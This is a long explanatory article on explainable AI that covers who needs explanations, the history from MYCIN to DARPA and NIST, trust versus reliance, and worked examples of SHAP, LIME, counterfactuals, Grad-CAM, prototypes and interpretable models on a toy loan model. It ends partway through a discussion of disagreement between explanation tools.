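# Explaining AI decisions: what explanation tools do for engineers, users and regulators, and how far they justify trust

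## Who needs an explanation of an AI decision, and for what?

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to show people why an AI system gave a particular output, such as a diagnosis, a fraud alert or a credit score. The explanation may be a ranked list of the inputs that counted most, a statement of what change would have altered the result, or a few sentences of reasons. People who build explanation tools usually say they want to increase trust in AI. How sensible that aim is depends on who asks for the explanation and what they will do with it.

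When a bank's model gives a loan application a low score and a loan officer has to sign the refusal, four people might ask for an explanation.

The engineer who maintains the model wants to know if it is broken. A feature attribution, which scores how much each input moved the output, can help her even if it lists two hundred cryptic variable names. If the branch code on the form outweighs the applicant's income, she knows where to start looking for the fault. The loan officer has only a few minutes to decide whether to overrule the model in a particular case, and two hundred variable names will not help him do that.

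The applicant wants an explanation she can act on or contest. Suppose the bank tells her that it would have approved the loan if her card debt had been 3,000 euros lower. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the output. It gives her a plan, or grounds for a complaint if the bank has her debt wrong. It is of little use to the engineer, because a broken model has counterfactuals too. The regulator needs to know whether the system is lawful and under control, and one applicant's card debt is little evidence of that. He needs to see the pattern over thousands of decisions and know who tested the model and on what data.

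Turek sorted users in a similar way in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 slide deck for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Developers use explanations to refine the system, end users to make and justify decisions, and regulators to check that the pattern of decisions is defensible and meets the rules. Turek has no separate category for the person affected by a decision, such as an applicant, who neither builds nor uses the system.

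### History

Programmers wrote explanation facilities long before neural networks came to dominate AI. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on drugs for infections, chained if-then rules, and *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes a separate explanation program alongside the one that ran the consultation. When MYCIN asked for a piece of information, a physician could type WHY to see the rule behind the question, and type WHY again to move up towards the goal that the rule served. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) justified such facilities in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* on the grounds that people are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, later listed four functions of explanations: helping builders find errors, assuring users that the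 reasoning is logical, persuading them to take unexpected advice, and teaching them what they do not know. Assurance and persuasion both aim at acceptance, and a persuasive explanation can lead users to accept bad advice as well as good. MYCIN's traces showed physicians which rules the program had used, but not why they should believe those rules. As *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out, the rules condensed deeper models of disease that the system did not state.

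Machine learning then removed even the readable trace, and DARPA responded by launching its explainable AI programme in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. The programme was aimed at end users such as intelligence analysts and operators of autonomous vehicles. Eleven teams built models and interfaces, and another studied the psychology of explanation. The evaluation plan compared people given full explanations, partial ones or none, with a conventional system as a control, and measured satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust separately. By 2021 the user studies had drawn 12,700 participants. Turek reported that they preferred systems that explained their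 decisions, but that explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for the help to matter. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the teams, found that people form wildly wrong mental models of AI systems, and that these are often hard to correct. In September 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of its own framework, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). It asks that a system give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes; that the intended audience understand them; that they correctly reflect how the system produced its output; and that the system operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its answer.

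### Models and explanations

A black-box model, usually a neural network with millions of weights, turns inputs into outputs in a way that people cannot follow by inspecting the model. An interpretable model, such as a scorecard that adds and subtracts points for income, debts and missed payments, is simple enough that its own structure explains its decisions.

Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, is interpretable in the same way. It computes z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ from an applicant's data x₁ … xₙ, fixed weights w₁ … wₙ and a constant b, then converts z into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The weights are the same for every applicant, so a list of them explains the whole model, which researchers call a global explanation. The products wᵢxᵢ show what pushed one applicant's score up or down, so they explain a single decision, which is called a local explanation.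 The applicant and the loan officer mostly need the local kind. A regulator who received only local explanations would have to piece the model together from them.

Explaining a black box takes a separate step after the model has given its output, and the result is called a post-hoc explanation. Phillips and colleagues note that the software that generates one can often work without access to the model's internals, by submitting inputs and collecting the outputs. Post-hoc explanations can be local or global, and a global one uses a second, more readable model to approximate the original. Both kinds can misdescribe the model, a risk that a scorecard avoids because its explanation is the computation itself.

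The usual reason for accepting that risk is accuracy. Gunning and Aha write that the best-performing methods are often the least explainable, and illustrate the trade-off with a graph they call notional. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose objection Phillips and colleagues record, denies that the trade-off is general. She would allow black boxes in high-stakes decisions only when no interpretable model performs as well. If she is right about credit scoring, a bank's need for post-hoc explanations of its refusals comes mostly from its own choice to use a black box.

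### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model actually computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the bank's model marked the applicant down because of her postcode, but the officer's screen gives "short credit history" as the main reason. The officer accepts this because short credit histories do worry lenders. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and he has no way of knowing that the postcode was the real reason.

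The NIST principles make a related distinction. Phillips and colleagues observe that the first two principles require only that a system offer explanations its audience can understand. The third, explanation accuracy, requires that the explanations be true of the system. They separate this from decision accuracy, which is whether the output itself was right. An explanation can be true or false whether or not the decision was right. For the loan officer, a true explanation of a wrong refusal may be the most valuable thing an explanation tool can produce, because it gives him a reason to overrule the refusal.

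A completely faithful explanation, which describes the full computation, may be useless to most of its readers, while a short one leaves things out. Phillips and colleagues give the example of the US weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which might score badly on accuracy because it omits why forecasters issued the warning. It is still the right explanation for people who need to take shelter. Leaving things out to suit a particular reader is more defensible than naming the wrong cause, though readers can find it hard to tell which has happened.

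### Trust and reliance

People often use "trust" for both a feeling and an action, which makes it hard to say what an explanation has achieved. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviews decades of research on trust between people and on pilots, plant operators and others who work with automated systems. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which a person's decision follows the system's advice.

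In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape the attitude of trust, the attitude shapes an intention, and circumstances help decide whether the person acts on it. Operators who trust a system may leave it off because they have no time to engage it. A loan officer who distrusts the model may follow it anyway, because overruling it means filling in a form and talking to his manager. So a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of decisions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes one way to get such a record, which is to ask people for their own decision, then show them the AI's recommendation and count how often those who disagreed with it switch. The paper treats switching as a sign of trust, though in Lee and See's terms it is reliance.

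Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following wrong advice. Lee and See mention the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

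Much overreliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output without checking it. When a system is highly reliable, people come to see other sources of information as redundant and leave the task entirely to the system. In the experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to watch the automation caught almost all its failures, while people who also had other tasks, including experienced pilots, caught fewer. Checking takes time, and Lee and See allow that relying on an imperfect system can be reasonable even though some errors will get through. Appropriate reliance in every case is an ideal that a loan officer with sixty files to review will not reach.

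### Trust that tracks reliability

Lee and See advise designers: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Two other properties matter as much. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable systems. Specificity is whether the trust attaches to particular functions and situations or to the system as a whole.

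An example from Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, shows what specificity is worth. Imagine a model that is right on 50 percent of yes-or-no decisions, so that a coin would do as well. An explanation then reveals that its errors fall mainly on one kind of applicant. To put invented numbers on it, say the model is right for 90 percent of salaried applicants and 10 percent of self-employed ones, and the two groups are equally large. An officer who knows this can follow the model for the salaried, do the opposite for the self-employed, and be right 90 percent of the time. The model is no better than before. He has learned when to believe it. (A regulator with the same explanation in hand would see a model that fails one group of applicants, and might want it withdrawn.)

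Jacovi and colleagues conclude that people always trust a system to do something in particular, which they call a contract. The officer's contract is that a borrower with a high score will repay, and his risk is a default. The applicant's is that she will get the loan she deserves at a fair rate. A model can fulfill one contract but not the other, so the claim that "people trust the system" is incomplete unless it specifies who trusts it and to do what.

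Under their definition, trust in a contract is warranted if the system's ability to keep the contract causes the trust. Researchers can test this by measuring how much people trust the model, secretly making it worse or replacing it with one that is always right, and measuring again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. If the officer trusts the model because the software looks expensive, his trust won't change when the model gets worse. Trust can be at the right level without being warranted, as his may have been at first, which is why *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes appropriate trust from warranted trust. The same experiment can test explanations. If adding them raises trust in a worsened model as much as in a sound one, the increase is unwarranted, even if users like the explanations.

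An explanation can also succeed by making people trust a system less. Jacovi and colleagues include warranted distrust of an untrustworthy model among the proper aims of explainable AI, along with making models more trustworthy and helping people to trust those that deserve it. If an officer reads an explanation, sees that the decision depended mostly on the postcode and stops using the model, the explanation has given him what he needed, although a survey of user satisfaction might well count it as a failure.

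Explanations are only one source of warranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues use "intrinsic trust" for trust that comes from seeing how the system reasons. The person must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match her prior idea of good reasoning on the task. An applicant who does not know how a sound lender weighs debt against income therefore gains no intrinsic trust from even the simplest decision tree. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, such as results on well-chosen test cases, a record in use, or the verdict of an expert who has examined the model. The expert need not be vulnerable to the system's decisions, and engineers and regulators are often in that position. For an applicant who cannot judge the reasoning herself, their checks may be a better ground for trust than any explanation the bank could send her.

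## How do explanation tools work?

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict the risk that an applicant will default, and refuses any loan with a predicted risk above 25 percent. To keep the arithmetic simple, this invented model uses only three yes-or-no inputs: low income (I), high debt (D) and a missed payment (M). These allow eight kinds of applicant, so the whole model fits in a table.

| Applicant's problems | Predicted risk of default | Decision |
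|---|---|---|
| None (the reference applicant) | 10% | Approve |
| I | 14% | Approve |
| D | 18% | Approve |
| M | 16% | Approve |
| I and D | 30% | Refuse |
| I and M | 20% | Approve |
| D and M | 24% | Approve |
| I, D and M | 40% | Refuse |

Real credit models have far too many inputs for a table like this, so people need tools to explain them. The small model is useful because anyone can check a tool's output against the complete table.

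The applicant with low income, high debt and a missed payment has a predicted risk of 40 percent, 30 points above the reference applicant, and she wants to know why. The obvious approach is to test one input at a time, but the effects measured this way don't add up to 30 points. Adding each problem on its own to the reference applicant's file raises the risk by 4, 8 and 6 points, a total of 18. Removing each problem on its own from her file lowers the risk by 16, 20 and 10 points, a total of 46.

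Both sums differ from 30 because the inputs interact. Low income and high debt together add 8 points beyond what they add separately, and another 4 points appear only when all three problems are present. Any method that gives each input a single score needs a rule for assigning those 12 points.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for a similar problem in game theory, how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the profit rises when she joins, over every group of colleagues she could join. To explain a model, researchers treat the inputs as the employees and the model's output as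 the profit.

The formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the exclamation mark is the factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the rest have the reference applicant's. The right-hand bracket is therefore the rise in risk when i joins S.

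We can turn the reference applicant into the refused one by switching on the refused applicant's three problems one at a time, in any of six orders. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of those orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Low income comes first in two of the six orders, after debt alone in one, after the missed payment alone in one, and last in two, so the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The table above gives every value of v.

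| Input | Rise when it comes first (weight 1/3) | Rise when it comes second (weight 1/6 each) | Rise when it comes last (weight 1/3) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 14 − 10 = 4 | after D, 30 − 18 = 12; after M, 20 − 16 = 4 | 40 − 24 = 16 | 9.3 |
| High debt | 18 − 10 = 8 | after I, 30 − 14 = 16; after M, 24 − 16 = 8 | 40 − 20 = 20 | 13.3 |
| Missed payment | 16 − 10 = 6 | after I, 20 − 14 = 6; after D, 24 − 18 = 6 | 40 − 30 = 10 | 7.3 |

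Before rounding, the three values add up to exactly 30. The rule splits the 12 points of interaction equally among the problems that produce them. Income and debt together produce 8 points, so each gets 4. The other 4 points need all three problems, so each gets a third. Low income therefore scores 4 points for its own effect, 4 for its interaction with debt and about 1.3 for the three-way interaction.

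Equal shares follow from Shapley's axioms, which *QuadraSHAP* (2026) lists. The scores must add up to the whole difference, interchangeable inputs must get equal scores, an input that never changes the output must get zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two games must be the same weighted sum of each game's scores. Only one set of scores satisfies all four axioms. These requirements are attractive for players who want a fair wage, but fairness to inputs such as income and debt doesn't matter. The axioms are therefore better read as a consistent convention for dividing up interactions than as a discovery about what caused the refusal.

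Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned the idea into the popular tool SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They showed that six existing methods all explain an output as a starting value plus a score for each input, and that only Shapley values give these scores three properties they wanted. The starting value and the scores add up to the model's output, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs.

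They also compared SHAP with people's own judgements. In one test, a patient with either a fever or a cough had a sickness score of 5, but a patient with both had a score of only 2. Thirty people recruited online divided the credit for the score of 2 between the two symptoms. Their answers matched SHAP much better than two rival methods. That is evidence that SHAP's scores are plausible, but the participants were explaining rules simple enough to understand completely.

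### What does it mean to leave an input out?

The formula uses the model's output for an applicant with, say, only her income "present". A loan model can't run on a form with blank boxes, so the calculation above filled them with the reference applicant's answers, a method that Chen and colleagues call baseline Shapley values. The choice of reference can change the scores a great deal, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Suppose the bank compares her with an applicant who also has high debt, because most of its customers do. The starting risk is now 18 percent, which leaves 22 percentage points to explain. Low income gets 14 of them (the average of 12 and 16), the missed payment gets 8 (the average of 6 and 10), and debt, which had the largest score before, gets zero.

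Both lists are correct, but they answer different questions. The applicant may ask why she is riskier than someone with no problems or than the bank's other indebted customers, and an explanation is hard to interpret if it doesn't state the comparison. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that data in rows and columns rarely offer a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the scores. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary zero can be by explaining the same prediction for the same man with two equivalent models that differ only in how they code sex. With a reference of all zeros, being male lowers the prediction by 10 if 1 stands for male, and has no effect if 1 stands for female.

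The usual remedy is to average over many reference people. In the marginal version, the tool fills the blanks with values from real records, regardless of the applicant's remaining inputs. In the conditional version, it draws only values that fit those inputs, so an applicant with a low income gets the debts that people with low incomes tend to have. The two versions differ when inputs are correlated. In a model that predicted mortality without using body mass index, conditional values still gave body mass index high importance, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. Marginal values give zero importance to an input that the model doesn't use, but calculating them requires running the model on people who could hardly exist, such as someone with a very high weight and a very low body mass index.

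*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) concludes that the uniqueness proof loses its meaning when the same formula can produce such different results. Chen and colleagues reply that every method of scoring correlated inputs has this problem, and that the versions suit different purposes. I find the reply persuasive only if users know which version produced the scores they see.

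An engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses needs marginal values. Conditional values spread credit across correlated inputs, so a regulator who suspects that the model uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity may learn more from them.

### Many inputs

The loan model needed eight predictions, one for each combination of problems. For n inputs, the exact calculation needs 2ⁿ predictions, which is about a million for 20 inputs and more than a million billion for 50. SHAP software therefore estimates the values, and Chen and colleagues count 24 distinct algorithms for doing so.

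The simplest kind draws a few of the possible orders at random and averages their results. If it drew "income, debt, missed payment" and the reverse, it would score income at 10, debt at 12 and the missed payment at 8, close to the exact scores of 9.3, 13.3 and 7.3. More draws bring the estimate closer, but two runs on the same applicant can give slightly different scores.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, finds the scores by fitting a line. Each combination of inputs is a data point, and the tool chooses the scores that best predict the model's output across all of them. For the loan model, it fixes the starting value at 10 and the total at 40, then finds the three scores with the smallest squared errors on the six profiles in between. These are again 9.3, 13.3 and 7.3. All six profiles count equally here because there are only three inputs. With more inputs, KernelSHAP gives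 most weight to combinations in which almost all or almost none of them are present, and it samples combinations instead of trying them all. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, this gave more accurate estimates than sampling random orders with the same number of queries.

Software can calculate Shapley values more quickly if it can use the model's structure. For a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value of an input is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ). TreeSHAP, a version for decision trees, can calculate marginal Shapley values for a given set of reference people without random error. For other models, researchers are still looking for better sampling methods. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports exact Shapley values only for its datasets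 with few inputs, because computing them for the rest is infeasible.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, builds on the observation that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole but still behave simply near one particular case (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). It works in four steps.

1. It makes many altered copies of the case by switching some of its features off. For the refused applicant, these are the other profiles in the table.
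2. It asks the model for a prediction on each copy, without looking inside the model.
3. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the predictions, so that errors on close copies count most.

LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g matches the black box f on the copies, and π gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Ω penalises complexity, for example by limiting the number of features in the explanation.

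To try this on the loan model, query all eight profiles once and halve the weight for each problem removed. The refused applicant's own file then counts 1, a file with one problem missing counts 1/2, and the reference applicant counts 1/8. The best-fitting sum is

risk = 4.1 + 11.1 (if income is low) + 15.1 (if debt is high) + 7.8 (if a payment is missed).

The ranking is the same as with SHAP, but the numbers differ, and they add up to 38.1 for the applicant whose real score is 40. LIME does not force the simple model to match the real score exactly, even for the case it explains. Lundberg and Lee criticise this and attribute it to weights that LIME's designers chose by rule of thumb.

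The definition of "close" also affects the scores. If all eight profiles count equally, the scores fall to 9, 13 and 7. If each problem removed cuts a profile's weight to a tenth, they rise to 14.6, 18.6 and 9.3, because the fit then depends mostly on the effect of removing one problem while the others remain. Someone has to choose this setting, and the loan officer who sees the bar chart probably won't know about it.

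LIME is convenient because it can describe a case in terms that people understand, even when the model uses different ones. For text, it leaves out some of the words. For images, it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys some of them out. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain why Google's Inception network labelled a photograph of an acoustic guitar as an electric one. The patches in LIME's explanation included the fretboard, which both instruments have. On a laptop, explaining a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds with 5,000 altered copies. Explaining one from Inception took about ten minutes.

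Ribeiro and colleagues also name cases where the tool must fail. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they have a sepia tint, no selection of patches can show this, since every patch has the tint. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained, no weighted sum will describe it well. The tool can at least measure how well its simple model fits the copies, and the researchers suggest showing this figure to the user.

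### Counterfactual explanations

The refused applicant may not care how the 30 points divide up. She wants the loan, and feature scores are a bad guide to getting it. If she paid off her debt, her profile would be low income and a missed payment, for which the model predicts 20 percent. That is below the limit of 25, so she would get the loan. But if she subtracted debt's SHAP score of 13.3 from her current 40, she would get 26.7 and might conclude that she would still be refused. Removing debt from her actual file shows its effect when it is added last, whereas the Shapley value is an average over all the orders in which the features can be added, and debt does not come last in most of them.

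Her counterfactuals can be read straight from the table:

- Without the high debt, her risk is 20 percent and the bank approves.
- Without the low income, her risk is 24 percent and the bank approves.
- Without the missed payment, her risk is 30 percent and the bank still refuses.

The missed payment raises her risk by 10 points, but fixing it alone would not change the decision. A letter listing it among the "main factors" would be accurate but could lead her to spend months disputing it.

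*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the general form. The model returned score p because certain variables had certain values; if they had had these other values, and everything else had stayed the same, it would have returned p′. There are usually countless changes that would do, so the best explanation is the smallest. To find it, a program looks for a new input x′ that minimises

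λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, x is the applicant's data, y′ is the output she wants, and d measures the distance between the old input and the new one. The program raises λ step by step, which makes missing the target more and more costly, until the output is close enough to y′. This is the same kind of calculation that trains a neural network, except that the weights stay fixed and the input moves.

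The hard part is choosing d, because it has to compare euros of debt with years in a job. The paper recommends dividing the size of each input's change by how much that input typically varies between people (its median absolute deviation), then adding up the results. Suppose debts typically vary by 2,000 euros and monthly incomes by 400. Cutting debt by 3,000 euros then counts as 1.5 and earning 800 euros more a month counts as 2, so the program would suggest cutting the debt. Adding up absolute changes also favours explanations that change one or two inputs a lot over those that change all of them a little, and a short list is easier to act on.

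An experiment in the paper shows that a poorly chosen distance measure can produce an impossible counterfactual. A small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score and race. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the program searched for changes that would lower his predicted result to the class average. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to its two real values, it proposed a grade average of minus 1.6. With the recommended distance, it kept his grade average the same and proposed an exam score of 32.4. For black students with below-average predictions, the program's answers included a change of race, which showed that the model used race. One such student would have had an average prediction if the exam score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and the student had been white. However,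 according to the paper, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part in the prediction.

Engineers already knew the search for the smallest change that alters a decision as a way to find adversarial perturbations. These are tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, that make a network label it differently. Mathematically, an adversarial perturbation is a counterfactual with a poorly chosen measure of distance, so the smallest change to an image may explain nothing to a person. With loans, the smallest change may be one the applicant can't make. She can't undo a missed payment, and if she takes a better-paid job, she may lose the benefit of her years with the same employer, which the counterfactual assumed would stay the same. The paper proposes offering several different counterfactuals and letting her choose.

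The opposite question, which of her problems are enough on their own for a refusal, is also useful. On the loan model, low income and high debt together are enough (30 percent), and no smaller set is. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes an IBM collection of eight tools, including the Contrastive Explanations Method, which produces both kinds of answer. It reports the minimum that would keep the decision as it is and the minimum addition that would change it.

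### Saliency maps and Grad-CAM

Feature scores make sense when the inputs have names, but an image classifier's inputs are pixels. A list of 50,000 pixel scores is hard to interpret, so the tools show them as a heat map laid over the picture. In the simplest saliency map, a pixel's score is the gradient, which is how fast the output for a class, such as "cat", would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Software computes all the gradients together by running the network's calculations backwards, as it does in training. Another approach covers one part of the image at a time with a patch and records how far the class output falls. This is easier to understand, but it needs a new prediction for every position of the patch.

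Pixel gradients give sharp maps, but the maps for different classes can be almost identical. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a photograph of a dog and a cat, for which the "cat" and "dog" maps barely differ. The paper's method, also called Grad-CAM, fixes this by using the last set of feature maps in a convolutional network. Such a network passes small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map that records where it found its pattern. Early filters respond to edges, while late ones may respond to ears or wheels.

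1. For each feature map, it computes the gradient of the class score at every position and averages the results. The average is a weight, which says roughly how much that pattern counts towards the class.
2. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the maps together.
3. It sets every negative total to zero and stretches the result over the original image.

Suppose a feature map for pointed ears has a weight of 0.8 for "cat", and one for a dog's muzzle has a weight of −0.5. Where the ear map is 2 and the muzzle map is 0, the weighted total is 1.6, so the heat map highlights the cat. Where the ear map is 0 and the muzzle map is 3, the total is −1.5. Negative totals are set to zero, so the heat map leaves the dog blank and the viewer never sees the evidence against "cat".

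The map is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last feature maps were 14-by-14 grids, so each cell covers a large block of the image. A viewer can see that the network responded to the cat but not that it responded to the stripes. To show both, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the coarse map by a sharp pixel-level one. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it takes far less computation than covering patches. But it needs access to the network's internals, so an outsider who can only submit images and read labels can't use it.

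On a standard test of finding objects in photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest highlighted region of each heatmap and counted a success only if both the box and the network's label were right. Grad-CAM failed on 56.5 percent of images and pixel gradients on 61.1 percent; the label alone was wrong on 30.4 percent. The test measures whether the map highlights the object, but a network can recognise a boat partly by the water around it. An accurate map would then highlight the water too and score worse. Separate tests are needed to check whether any of these outputs describes what the model computed.

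### Similar cases and prototypes

A loan officer or a doctor may find it more natural to compare a case with earlier ones than to read a list of scores. Arya and colleagues imagine a loan officer checking a recommendation to approve a loan for Alice. For this task they propose ProtoDash, a tool that selects a few past applicants, called prototypes, who resemble Alice but differ from one another. It weights each prototype by how well it represents her.

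The IBM software also shows which details make a prototype similar to the applicant. For each input, it takes the difference between the two people and divides it by the input's standard deviation (a measure of how much people usually differ). It then converts the result, d, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula e^(−d). Identical debts score 1, debts one standard deviation apart score 0.37, and debts three apart score 0.05. An officer can use these scores to see that a past borrower matches Alice on income and debt but not on age.

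If most of the people like Alice repaid their loans, he has a reason to approve hers that does not depend on the model. This is also the method's weakness as an explanation, because ProtoDash measures similarity in the data, and the model may have treated those people quite differently or ignored the inputs on which they match. Other tools in the same family look for the training examples that most influenced a prediction, which ties the examples more closely to the model. Both kinds of tool show one customer's file to someone handling another's, and Vidal and Ferry's survey of trustworthy machine learning lists explanations among the things that can leak private data.

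Arya and colleagues also offer the officer a model that gives reasons in words. Their method, Teaching Explanations for Decisions, trains a model on past cases and the reasons experts gave for them, so that it predicts a reason with each decision. Since they had no dataset with such reasons, they wrote 25 rules about why employees leave a company and used them to generate 10,000 artificial employees. The predicted reason will be in language that the officer's colleagues use, but it is a second prediction and could be wrong even when the decision is right. The same doubt applies, on a much larger scale, to explanations that language models write about their own answers.

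### Interpretable models

All the tools so far explain a black box that already exists. The alternative is to build a model that people can read. This is easy for the loan decisions. An applicant gets 2 points for low income, 2 for high debt and 1 for a missed payment, and the lender refuses anyone with 4 points or more. This scorecard reproduces all eight decisions in the table, and an applicant can check her own decision in her head.

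It doesn't reproduce the risks, which the bank might need for setting interest rates. An additive model, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d), does better. Each input contributes separately, and each contribution can be any curve. Risk might rise steeply with debt up to a certain level and then flatten out, and the bank could plot that curve and show it to a regulator. But a purely additive model can't express interactions between inputs. If the bank adds the separate effects to the starting risk, an applicant with low income and high debt has an estimated risk of 10 + 4 + 8 = 22 percent and gets a loan, although the original model put her risk at 30 percent.

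The repair is to add a term for that pair:

risk = 10 + 4 (I) + 8 (D) + 6 (M) + 8 (I and D together).

This is exactly right for seven of the eight profiles, but gives 36 percent instead of 40 for the applicant with all three problems. Adding a term for all three problems together would correct that. With enough terms, though, the method stops being readable. Arya and colleagues doubt how interpretable a model with tens of rules is, and their software plots the separate effects as curves so that users can study the combinations separately.

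Keeping a model short makes it harder to train. With p candidate inputs there are 2ᵖ possible selections, and no fast general method is known for finding the best short linear model. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that exact methods could handle hundreds to a few thousand inputs in 2016, and that a 2026 method that runs on graphics chips can handle up to 100,000. They also give a reason to expect that readable models will often be good enough. On many tasks, several models with different structures reach almost the same accuracy, so a bank can choose among them for other qualities. This supports Rudin's side of the argument over accuracy, although each bank still has to test it on its own data.

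A bank can keep its black box and still get a readable summary of it by training a simple model, called a global surrogate, on the black box's outputs instead of on what borrowers actually did. For the loan model, the surrogate can be a single rule that refuses anyone with low income and high debt. This rule matches every decision but leaves out missed payments, which add between 6 and 10 points to the predicted risk. A bank executive who read it would wrongly conclude that missed payments make no difference. If the bank lowered its limit from 25 to 22 percent, it would start refusing people with high debt and a missed payment, and the surrogate would be wrong about them.

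### What each tool offers to whom

An outside auditor may be able to query the model but not see its internals, which rules out the tools that Arya and colleagues call white-box. Engineers inside a company can usually do both, so they can use these tools and also study the network's internal parts directly.

| Tool | What the output looks like | What it needs from the model | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
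| SHAP | A score for each input: income +9.3, debt +13.3, missed payment +7.3 | Many predictions; faster versions read the model's structure | Engineers; regulators, if they have scores for many cases; loan officers, if the list is short and names the comparison |
| LIME | A short list of weighted features, words or image patches | Many predictions | Engineers; decision-makers who know the subject |
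| Counterfactual explanation | "With lower debt, you would have got the loan" | Many predictions; gradients speed up the search | Applicants and other affected people |
| Saliency map, Grad-CAM | A heat map over an image | Gradients; Grad-CAM also needs internal feature maps | Engineers; specialists who read the images, such as radiologists |
| Similar cases and prototypes | A few past cases, with the matching details marked | Nothing for ProtoDash, which uses the data; training details for tools that trace influence | Loan officers, doctors and other decision-makers |
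| Global surrogate | A rule, a small decision tree or a short formula | Predictions for many cases | Executives and regulators, as a first overview |
| Interpretable model | A scorecard, a list of rules or a set of curves | The model itself must have this form | Engineers and regulators for the whole model; officers and applicants for one decision |

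## Do the explanations describe what the model really does?

The refused applicant in the loan model could receive two different lists of reasons, both correct. One list ranks her problems by how much each would affect someone with a clean file. Adding each problem on its own to the reference applicant's file puts debt first, the missed payment second and low income last. The other list ranks the problems by how much each affects her, which is measured by removing each one on its own from her file. Low income then moves up to second place, the same rank it gets from Shapley values.

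So a conflict between two explanations doesn't prove that either misdescribes the model. Real models have no complete table to check against, so an engineer who sees two different lists can't easily tell whether the tools measure different things or one of them has failed.

### Disagreement between tools

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several tools on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often got conflicting results. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different tools were not comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation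 and against it in another.

The researchers turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two lists have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also appear in the same position. The applicant's two lists have a feature agreement of 1, because both contain all three problems, but a rank agreement of 1/3, because only debt is in the same position in both.

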